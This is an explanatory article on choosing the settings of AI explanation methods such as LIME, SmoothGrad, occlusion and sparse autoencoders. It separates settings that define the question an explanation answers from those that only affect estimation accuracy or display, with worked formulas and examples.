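# Choosing the settings of explanation methods and interpreting what they mean

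## What explanation methods do and which settings they leave open

Explanation methods are procedures for learning why a trained AI model produced a particular output or what its internal parts represent. Many produce attributions, which are numbers that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a photograph, software usually draws these as a heatmap over the image. Nearly every method also has settings (researchers call them free parameters or hyperparameters), which are values the user must choose because the method does not determine them. Different values can give different explanations of the same output. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) explained why a classifier had labelled a photograph "match stick" by sliding a square patch over the image and recording how the prediction changed. With a larger patch, a larger area around the flame appeared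 to be evidence for the label.

The simplest attribution method has no settings. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes slightly. But gradient heatmaps are noisy, and a pixel that matters can have a gradient near zero if the output has already levelled off. Bansal and colleagues explain that the methods meant to fix these faults introduce settings. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, so the user must choose the number of copies and the amount of noise. Integrated gradients averages them along a straight path from a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image, to the actual image, so the user must choose the baseline and the number of steps. Any method that covers part of an image also requires a choice of what to cover it with.

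### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most widely used methods that work by covering up parts of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave roughly like a simple linear model near one input. LIME needs only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version step by step.

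LIME first divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. By default it uses an algorithm called quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that are densely clustered. The user can choose another segmentation algorithm. The choice matters because LIME gives attributions only to whole patches, so if one patch covers both the flame and the wood of a match, no later step can separate them. For text, LIME uses words instead of superpixels, and for tables it uses columns.

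LIME then makes altered copies of the image by hiding patches at random. If there are $d$ patches, copy $i$ has a list $z_i$ of $d$ zeros and ones, and a fair coin toss decides each entry. A one leaves the patch as it was, and a zero means that LIME overwrites it. A pixel $u$ in patch $j$, with original value $x_u$, therefore gets the value

$$x_{i,u} = z_{i,j}\,x_u + (1 - z_{i,j})\,r_u ,$$

where $r_u$ is the replacement. By default the replacement is the mean colour of the patch, though the user can choose a single colour such as black for all of them. There is no way to leave the space empty, since an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. Other kinds of data raise the same difficulty. In text, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, LIME can delete a word or put a placeholder in its position, and in a table it can draw a substitute value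 from some distribution. The number of altered copies, $n$, is also up to the user.

Next LIME runs the model on every copy and records the outputs $y_i$, for example the probability of "match stick". It gives each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more:

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(\frac{-D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D_i = 1 - \sqrt{1 - s_i/d} .$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of hidden patches in copy $i$, $D_i$ is the cosine distance between its list of zeros and ones and a list of all ones, and $\nu$ is the kernel width (or bandwidth), which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At the default width of 0.25, the weight is about 0.98 for a copy with a tenth of its patches hidden, about 0.50 with half hidden, and about 0.02 with nine tenths hidden. The distance depends only on how many patches LIME has hidden, so overwriting a patch of uniform blue sky with its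 own mean colour lowers the weight as much as overwriting a face, even though it barely changes the picture.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the same kind of kernel as Garreau and Mardaoui, but with $\sigma^2$ in the denominator instead of $2\nu^2$. Setting $\sigma$ and $\nu$ to the same number therefore gives a narrower neighbourhood under Ribeiro and colleagues' formula, even with the same distance measure.

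Finally LIME fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the zeros and ones. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(y_i - \beta^\top z_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2 ,$$

with an extra constant term for the intercept. This is weighted ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on large coefficients. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution, and the software highlights the patches with the largest positive ones.

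| Step | Setting | Default in the image version |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the image | Segmentation algorithm | Quickshift |
| Hide patches | Replacement | Mean colour of the patch |
| Hide patches | Number of altered copies, $n$ | 1,000 |
| Weight the copies | Kernel width, $\nu$ | 0.25 |
| Fit the linear model | Ridge penalty, $\lambda$ | 1 |
| Display the result | Patches highlighted | Usually the top five |

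Some of these settings matter more than others. With 1,000 copies and around 100 patches, the squared errors far outweigh the ridge penalty, and Garreau and Mardaoui set the penalty to zero in their analysis. The replacement, however, helps determine what a coefficient means. They show that with a very wide kernel and many copies, a patch's coefficient approaches the model's average output when the patch is visible minus its average output when the patch is replaced. A patch that matters a great deal to the model can therefore get a coefficient near zero if the replacement looks like it.

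The defaults are not part of LIME's definition either. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden patches, and they selected a fixed number of patches, ten in their image example, before fitting the weights.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for examining the inside of a model, usually a language model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into an activation, a long list of numbers. Each number, or neuron, often doesn't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

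The leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. Suppose a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are present at any moment, the network can use the extra directions with only slight interference between them. An activation would then be a sum of a few feature directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Any single neuron would respond slightly to many such directions, which would explain the odd mixtures.

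An SAE is a small network that tries to undo the sum. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $a$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$a = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. In the basic version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $a$ is a latent, and each latent has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction that the decoder adds when the latent is active. Researchers hope that each latent captures one feature. Early work called both "features", but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish them because whether a latent has captured a real feature is often in question.

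Training adjusts the SAE to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers want a low L0, which is the average number of latents active per token, but a count makes a poor training signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that almost any small change to an activation leaves the count unchanged, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. Researchers therefore penalise the sum instead. An SAE could lower this penalty without activating fewer latents by making every activation tiny and every decoder column long, so designers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also shrinks the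 activations of latents that should be strongly active.

The sparsity of an SAE is one of its two main settings. Under the loss above, the user can control L0 only indirectly, by choosing $\lambda$, training the SAE, counting the active latents and trying again. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a more direct method, TopK, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. It drops the penalty from the loss, so the user chooses $k$ directly. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a latent counts as off, and the user again controls sparsity by adjusting a penalty coefficient. According to Barez and colleagues, reported values of $k$ commonly range from 32 to 150.

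The other main setting is the dictionary size, the total number of latents. Researchers often give it as a multiple of the activation's length, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) makes that ratio an explicit hyperparameter. Sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

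A user who doubts a LIME kernel width can rerun the explanation with another, but changing an SAE's L0 or dictionary size requires training a new SAE or finding a published one with the desired settings. Every later analysis that uses the SAE also depends on those settings.

### Why ordinary tuning does not carry over

The standard way to choose a classifier's settings is to hold some labelled examples back from training, try several values of a setting, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the held-back examples. This method needs correct labels, which don't exist for explanations of a real model. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that there is no oracle to supply them. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still gives this lack as the reason explanation methods are hard to evaluate.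 The problem is worst for methods that are sensitive to their settings, since *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation techniques, notes that high sensitivity makes tuning more difficult.

Judging an explanation against a region that someone has drawn on the image by hand can penalise a correct explanation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) observes that a classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them. An explanation that correctly highlighted the grass would then be scored down for missing the cow. A hand-drawn region also stays the same whichever model is being explained, which Rawal and colleagues regard as disqualifying. Another option is to explain a linear model and treat its coefficients as the correct answer, but linear models are the ones for which people least need an explanation method. Rawal and colleagues object that this compares the explanation of every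 input with one fixed answer, although the explanations should vary from input to input.

Researchers often check an attribution against the model's own behaviour. The best-known checks are the deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues. For deletion, they remove pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. If the attribution has found the pixels the model relies on, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. For insertion, they start with an image stripped of detail and add the original pixels back in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a large area is good.

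These scores need no labels, but as with LIME, someone must choose what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because adding pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and the classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon. Rawal and colleagues raise the more fundamental concern that scores of this type may just favour explanation methods that make similar changes to the input. Like methods such as LIME, these scores assume that the effect of an artificial change to an input shows how important that input is.

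Researchers can test an SAE on toy data with known features, but nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this but still argue that L0 has a correct value. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They looked for an equivalent of the held-out loss that guides ordinary training and found nothing satisfactory, so they combined evidence from reading through latents by hand, checking how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error, and studying toy models.

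The quantity that each method minimises is not a reliable guide to choosing its settings. LIME minimises the weighted error of the linear fit, but the replacement and the kernel width are part of the definition of that error, so a user who changes them is no longer measuring the same thing. If the replacement were identical to the original pixels, every altered copy would equal the original image, the output would never vary, and the linear model would fit perfectly with a coefficient of zero for every patch. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case for SAEs. With an unlimited dictionary and a single active latent per token, an SAE could rebuild every activation without error by having a latent for each possible activation, but it would reveal no structure in the model.

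## Working out what a setting means before choosing it

A user who has no correct explanation to tune against needs another reason to prefer one value of a setting, and the natural place to look is what the resulting numbers measure at each value. The inventors of a method often don't specify this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give LIME's neighbourhood and the sparsity of SAEs as examples of free parameters that nobody has clearly tied to the content of the explanation. Nine of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed reported that it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

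### Three kinds of setting

Statisticians planning a drug trial face a similar problem and handle it in two steps. They first define the estimand, which is the quantity they want to know, and then choose how to estimate it. The estimand might be the average outcome if every patient received the new drug minus the average outcome if every patient received the old one. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) explains that the estimand does not depend on the estimation method. Enrolling more patients brings the estimate closer to the estimand, but replacing the old drug with a placebo changes the estimand itself.

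A Shapley value is a feature's share of credit under a method from game theory. It is the difference the feature makes when it joins a group of other features, averaged over all the groups it could join. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) sort 24 algorithms by how each removes a feature, which determines what the value measures, and by how each approximates the average. The algorithms approximate it because the work of an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features.

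Some settings affect only the presentation, which makes three kinds in all:

| Kind | What it fixes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question-defining | What the attribution measures | What LIME puts in a hidden patch; the baseline of integrated gradients; LIME's kernel width; how the image is divided into regions |
| Estimation | How accurately the software computes it | Number of altered copies; number of integration steps; random seed |
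| Display | How much of the result the reader sees | Number of features listed; cap on the colour scale |

Chen and colleagues show how much a question-defining setting can change an attribution. They take a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, and compute Shapley values for a man against a baseline of all zeros. Coding men as 0 gives his gender an attribution of zero, and coding them as 1 gives it −10, although the two versions of the model are equivalent. Both numbers are correct, because the all-zeros baseline is male under the first coding and female under the second, so the method compares the man with a different person each time. More computation would not reconcile them. Using an average person as the baseline removes the effect of the coding, but that person is half male and half female, a value that never occurs in the data.

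Kernel width belongs in the same row of the table because it determines the size of the neighbourhood that LIME's coefficients describe. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) generalises this idea by treating several existing methods as fits of a simple model to the original one. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the error of the fit.

A display setting does not change the attributions, so its best value depends on the reader. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant, who needs a short list in which every item would change the decision, with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who may accept a long list with some false leads to avoid missing a real one.

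Some settings that seem to affect only the display can also change the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues' version of LIME selects a set number of patches before fitting weights to them, so changing that number can change the weights. If LIME instead fits a weight to every patch and then highlights the top five, the number affects only the picture. Similarly, multiplying a gradient heatmap by the pixel values gives sharper pictures, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 then always gets an attribution of zero. If 0 means black, the multiplication in effect introduces an all-black baseline, and the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

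### A test for estimation settings

To test whether a setting only affects accuracy, a user can run the method at two values of it while increasing the computation. If the two explanations converge on the same answer, it is an estimation setting, but if they converge on different answers, it changes what the explanation measures. For a setting that is itself an amount of computation, such as the number of samples, the user only needs to keep raising it and check whether the explanation stops changing.

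SmoothGrad shows both outcomes. For an image $x$ and a model output $f$, it computes the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) .$$

As the number of copies $n$ grows, this average approaches the expected gradient $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines this quantity separately from the sample average. It depends on the noise level $\sigma$ but not on $n$ or the random seed. Smilkov and colleagues saw the same pattern in their heatmaps, which showed little visible change beyond about 50 copies but looked different at each new noise level.

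The number of steps in integrated gradients is an estimation setting, because the steps approximate an integral whose value doesn't depend on how many are used. LIME's ridge penalty, at a fixed strength, is also an estimation setting, because each altered copy adds its squared error to the sum, so the penalty has less influence as the number of copies grows.

Passing the test does not make an answer meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses then found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Attribution methods and SAEs can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and averaging over more samples would only make such explanations more stable. The paper recommends testing each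 explanation against explicit alternative hypotheses and asking whether the question is identifiable, meaning whether the available evidence could single out one answer.

### SmoothGrad's noise level

SmoothGrad's noise level changes what the heatmap describes, though it is easy to mistake for an estimation setting because the method is meant to clean up noisy heatmaps. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that a model's gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny changes to the image, so a local average is more meaningful than the gradient at one point. These fluctuations are real features of the model rather than measurement error, and Smilkov and colleagues allow that a noisy heatmap may faithfully describe what the network does. With no added noise, the heatmap describes how the output responds to a minute change in each pixel, while at a noise level of 20% of the pixel range, it describes the average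 of that response over many visibly grainy copies of the image.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, made this precise for a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. They showed that its attributions are proportional to

$$\int \lVert\omega\rVert^2 \, S_f(\omega)\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2}\, d\omega .$$

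Here $\omega$ is a frequency that measures how rapidly the model's output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in a picture is. $S_f(\omega)$ is the strength of that frequency in the model. The factor $\lVert\omega\rVert^2$ comes from taking gradients and gives more weight to rapid variation, while the exponential comes from the added noise and suppresses it. Their product peaks at $\lVert\omega\rVert = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise level halves the frequency that gets the most weight. If the output varies rapidly with one pixel and slowly with another, the first pixel can rank higher at a low noise level and the second at a high one. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that changing this variant's settings can reverse its ranking of pixels in this way.

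They also propose an optimal noise level, the one at which the filter best matches the model's own mix of frequencies. They call this level optimal because it extracts the most information, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. A fixed rule like this makes heatmaps from different studies easier to compare, since users no longer choose the level themselves, but it doesn't make heatmaps at other noise levels wrong.

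Noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values, producing images that could not exist. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures the probability of this happening to a pixel. At the recommended noise level of 20% of the valid range, the probability is about 1% for a mid-grey pixel and about 50% for a pure black one. Taking more samples does not reduce it, so a SmoothGrad heatmap partly describes the model's behaviour on impossible inputs.

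### The size of an occlusion patch

With occlusion, the sliding-patch method that Bansal and colleagues used on the match, a smaller patch measures something different, so the finer heatmap it gives isn't a more accurate version of the same one. Suppose a classifier needs only one of two stripes to recognise a zebra. A small patch that covers one stripe at a time changes nothing, so both stripes get an attribution of zero. A larger patch that covers both removes all the evidence, so the whole area gets a high attribution.

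*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives the general rule that a patch's attribution is the sum of its pixels' separate effects and the effects of all the interactions among them. A larger patch includes more interactions, so averaging the scores of smaller patches does not recover its score. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) observed that maps of an elephant photograph made with different patch sizes were not simple averages of one another. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) likewise found that only the maps made with larger patches focused on the image's main subject.

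*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) effectively ran this test on a related method, which fills each covered patch with sampled replacements and averages over them. Heatmaps made with up to 128 samples looked the same as those made with 1,024, and the paper used eight. Patch size did affect the heatmaps. For example, larger patches made the beak and face stand out in a photograph of a dowitcher, a wading bird.

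*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single group, because it removes a patch only when the rest of the image is present. On this view, occlusion is an inaccurate estimate, and someone who wants Shapley values could improve on it by sampling more groups. The test works only once the user has said what the method should estimate. Even then, patch size is still part of the question, since the Shapley values depend on how the user has divided the image.

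### The sparsity of an SAE

The amount of training an SAE gets behaves much like an estimation setting. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, followed training runs of 500 million tokens and found that many scores had reached most of their final value by 50 million. The effect of L0 does not fade with more training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data in which two features were active on average, started an SAE at the correct solution, and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from the correct features. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected reconstruction error, so training for longer cannot help.

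Researchers interpret the setting in three ways. Most commonly, they treat it as a neutral trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. They plot the error against L0 and prefer the type of SAE with the lower error at a given sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that such plots imply that any sufficiently low L0 is as valid as any other, and that users need only decide how much error to tolerate.

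They themselves think the correct L0 is a fact about the model. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that activations are sums of a few feature directions. If so, some number of features is active on an average token, and the SAE's L0 should match that number. A wrong L0 would be a false assumption, like telling a clustering program to find three groups in data that contain five.

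Users can also treat L0 as a level of detail, like the scale of a map. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trained a single SAE so that the user can pick any L0 up to 128 afterwards. Over that range, it reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately at fixed L0 values. *SAEBench* found that no single L0 was best for every task, which is a reason to want several levels. A lower L0 often gives latents that people find easier to interpret, while a higher one gives better reconstruction.

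Neither result rules out a correct value. An SAE can reconstruct activations well at many levels of sparsity without having the right latents at each, because at a low L0 it can reduce its error by blending features that tend to occur together. The case for a correct value is also incomplete, since the cleanest evidence comes from artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built to satisfy the hypothesis. A user who believes there is a correct L0 should try to measure it, while one who treats L0 as a choice of how much detail to show should say what the detail is for.

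### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give a general account of what it takes for an explanation to mean something. They argue that an explanation method reduces a function to a few numbers, as a statistic like the mean reduces a distribution of incomes to one. In their notation, the method is a map $F(f, \mathcal{D}, x)$ that takes a model $f$, a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a particular input $x$, and returns a short list of numbers. LIME and Shapley values fit this definition, and so do error rates and fairness measures.

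Bordt and colleagues argue that a statistic that fits the definition is useful only if it also has an interpretation. This means that it must formalise an intuitive concept, and the link between the two must be clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this requirement because they report a nearby input that would have received a different prediction, which answers the question of what would need to change. They think most attribution methods do not meet it. These methods are all supposed to identify the important features, yet they often disagree, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept of importance. In computability theory, by contrast, several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which gave mathematicians good reason to think they had captured the intuitive idea.

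When a statistic lacks an interpretation, people supply their own. Bordt and colleagues compare this with the p-value, which scientists still misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, even though it has a correct interpretation. Similarly, users of attributions assume that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant to the prediction. Benchmarks don't solve this problem. Statisticians know that outliers shift the mean more than the median, so they choose between the two based on what they want to find out, not by scoring both on a collection of sample distributions.

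The argument about whole methods also applies to settings. LIME with black replacements and LIME with mean-colour replacements are different maps $F$, just as the mean and the median are different statistics. The first measures how the model's output changes when a region goes black, and the second measures how it changes when the region loses its internal detail. A user who can put both meanings into words can choose the one closer to the original question. The number of altered copies doesn't need this interpretation, because it affects only how closely the software approximates $F$. The example of computability also suggests that a user can safely leave a setting such as the replacement vague if every reasonable choice ranks the same region first, because it then matters less which sense of "important" the user had in mind.

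Bordt and colleagues extend the argument to SAEs. They would ask whether a trained dictionary relates to any intuitive concept and which concrete questions it can answer. They reject the view that an explanation of a model should resemble a person's account of their own behaviour, because they consider the similarity superficial.

### Purposes and definitions

Different purposes for an explanation call for different settings. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Freiesleben and König (2023) criticise the belief that researchers only need to find the best technique and its best settings, such as "the ideal baseline", to get the best explanation every time. They also complain that many papers introduce a method with theorems and attractive heatmaps but never name a purpose it serves.

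Freiesleben and König give the example of a counterfactual explanation. The method should hold age fixed for a person who wants to know how to get a better decision next time, because they can't become younger. It must let age vary for a person who suspects age discrimination and needs to know whether a different age would have changed the decision. The list of features that may change is a setting, and only the purpose of the explanation can determine it. They therefore think every paper that proposes a method should explain how its settings affect the interpretation of the results. They add that people who disagree about how to sample altered inputs often actually disagree about what the explanation should describe, such as the model itself or the part of the world it predicts.

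Moshkovitz and colleagues call for the whole field to put definitions before new methods. They used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and only 11% as giving a formal definition of what the explanation should achieve. In a small manual check, the researchers agreed with 88% of its answers.

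They consider the objection that theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning, where engineers found architectures that worked long before anyone could explain why. They reply that predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, and explanation methods have nothing comparable. The history of SmoothGrad gives some support to both sides. Mehrpanah and colleagues worked out what the noise level does eight years after the method appeared, and Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas for LIME's coefficients also came years after LIME, so a definition can still be useful when it comes late. But in the meantime SmoothGrad's users had to rely on the advice of Smilkov and colleagues, who judged by eye that 10% to 20% noise tends to look right and found that the ideal level varied from image to image. Choosing by appearance is risky because, as Mehrpanah and colleagues warn, people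 are tempted to look for settings that produce the explanation they expected.

### Whether settings should matter at all

Other researchers treat any dependence on settings as a defect. Subhash and colleagues, who collected the mathematical properties researchers want explanations to have, write that explanations should ideally be insensitive to the settings that generate them. Bansal and colleagues call this robustness a key requirement. They argue that people often choose settings at random or by trial and error, so an explanation that depends heavily on them is hard to reproduce and may be incorrect.

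This is right for estimation settings. Bansal and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change the explanation, and the choice of seed doesn't reflect any difference in what the user wants to know. The remedy is to take more samples or, where that would take too much computation, to report how much the results vary.

The demand is much harder to defend for question-defining settings. Subhash and colleagues illustrate it with SmoothGrad's number of samples and noise level, but only the number of samples stops mattering as computation grows. In the same passage, they write that the appropriate baseline depends on the task and the domain. If so, changing the baseline can legitimately change the explanation, as it did for the man whose gender had an attribution of 0 against a male baseline and −10 against a female one.

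Insensitivity is also easy to achieve, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly robust to all its settings. Subhash and colleagues see this danger with changes to the input. They want an explanation to be robust to such changes only as far as it stays faithful to the model, and they expect it to change when someone replaces the model's weights with random ones.

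Explanations should still be stable when a setting changes in a way that doesn't affect the user's question. Someone who covers parts of an image to learn whether a classifier relies on the flame of a match has no reason to prefer black to very dark grey for the covered pixels, or a patch 50 pixels wide to one of 53. If such changes move the flame from first to fifth in the ranking of important regions, the user doesn't yet have an answer and should report the disagreement as uncertainty. But a patch the size of the flame and a patch the size of the whole match answer different questions, and a method that gave the same heatmap for both could be missing something about the model.

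## Choosing what LIME removes and what it puts in its place

When LIME explains an image, the meaning of its coefficients depends largely on how the image is divided into regions and what replaces a hidden region. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the exact effect of both choices for models simple enough to analyse by hand.

### The replacement in a linear model

A linear model multiplies the value $x_u$ of each pixel by a fixed weight $w_u$ and adds up the products. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, with enough altered copies, LIME's coefficient for region $j$ approaches

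$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} w_u\,(x_u - r_u) ,$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the region and $r_u$ is the replacement value. The kernel width doesn't appear in the formula. In a linear model, hiding a region changes the output by the same amount whatever else is hidden, so it makes no difference which copies LIME weights most heavily.

The replacement makes a large difference. Take an image with two regions of three pixels each, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

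| Region | Pixel values | Model weights | Mean colour | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last three columns give the coefficients under each replacement. Region B has a mean of 0.6 and only its third pixel has any weight, so mean-colour replacement gives it a coefficient of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Region A is a uniform 0.9, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing and its coefficient is 0. A comes first by a wide margin with black replacement, but white replacement makes its coefficient negative and B's 0.

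All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. The model's output is 3.7 for the original image. For the fully replaced image, it is 3.3 with mean colour, 0 with black and 4.0 with white, and the coefficients in each column add up to the difference between the original and replaced outputs. Replacing regions with black measures how much of the output each region's brightness contributes. Using the mean colour measures how much each region's internal detail matters, which for region A is not at all. Using white measures the effect of each region being darker than white, which is an odd thing to measure in a photograph but a natural one in a scanned page, where white is blank paper.

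Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a white handwritten digit on a black background, using a linear model whose largest weights were in the lower right corner. One region in that corner contained only black pixels, so its coefficient was zero when the replacement was black, despite the model's large weights there.

The formula is still somewhat informative for real classifiers, which are not linear. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced each weight with the averaged gradient from integrated gradients, using the replacement image as the baseline. On 1,000 photographs, they compared the five regions the adapted formula ranked highest with LIME's own top five. The overlap, measured as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.99 for a very small network and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large ones, against about 0.05 for a random choice. For large networks,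 the formula is therefore a rough guide to which regions LIME will highlight and why changing the replacement can reorder them.

### Shapes that cross a boundary

The division into regions matters most when a model needs several parts of an image together. Garreau and Mardaoui's example is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape and the replacement is black. If the whole shape lies inside one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, as one would hope. If the shape is spread over $p$ regions and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about

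$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}} .$$

With a wide kernel, a region's coefficient compares the average output when the region is visible with the average when it is hidden. The detector outputs 0 if any part of the shape is hidden, so a nonzero output requires the other $p-1$ regions to be visible too. LIME hides each of them with probability $1/2$, so they are all visible with probability $1/2^{p-1}$. A narrower kernel reduces this effect because it gives more weight to copies in which most regions are visible.

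If the shape is split between two regions, each gets half the coefficient that a single region would get. If it is split among five, each gets a sixteenth, and together they get less than a third. A finer division can therefore make decisive evidence look weak. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the coefficient halves however little of the shape falls into a second region.

The two choices also interact. With mean-colour replacement, a region whose average is above the threshold still satisfies the detector after LIME overwrites it, so its coefficient is close to zero even though it contains part of the shape.

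### How classifiers react to plain colours

These simple models treat a black region as a region with low values, but a trained image classifier may treat it as an object. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a freight car that a classifier recognised with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.39, but greying out random regions of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen also ran LIME on 200 photographs, and the classifier put about a fifth of the 100,000 altered copies into just three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

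Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this problem missingness bias and measured its effect on LIME. They blacked out small squares of photographs and gave the altered images to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. As they blacked out more squares, the model increasingly predicted a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to what the image showed. The order of removal hardly mattered, since the predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first. Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight different replacement colours, compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours, and found little more agreement than between randomly generated lists.

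In the linear example, the disagreement between black and white was legitimate because the two colours correspond to different questions. The disagreement here is harder to defend. LIME's coefficients correctly describe what ResNet-50 does with patchy images, but if the model is reacting to the pattern of holes, they reveal little about how it uses the flatworm or the freight car. A follow-up test by Jain and colleagues supports this reading. They removed the top-ranked regions and recorded how often the prediction changed, and for ResNet-50, LIME's explanation did no better than a random one.

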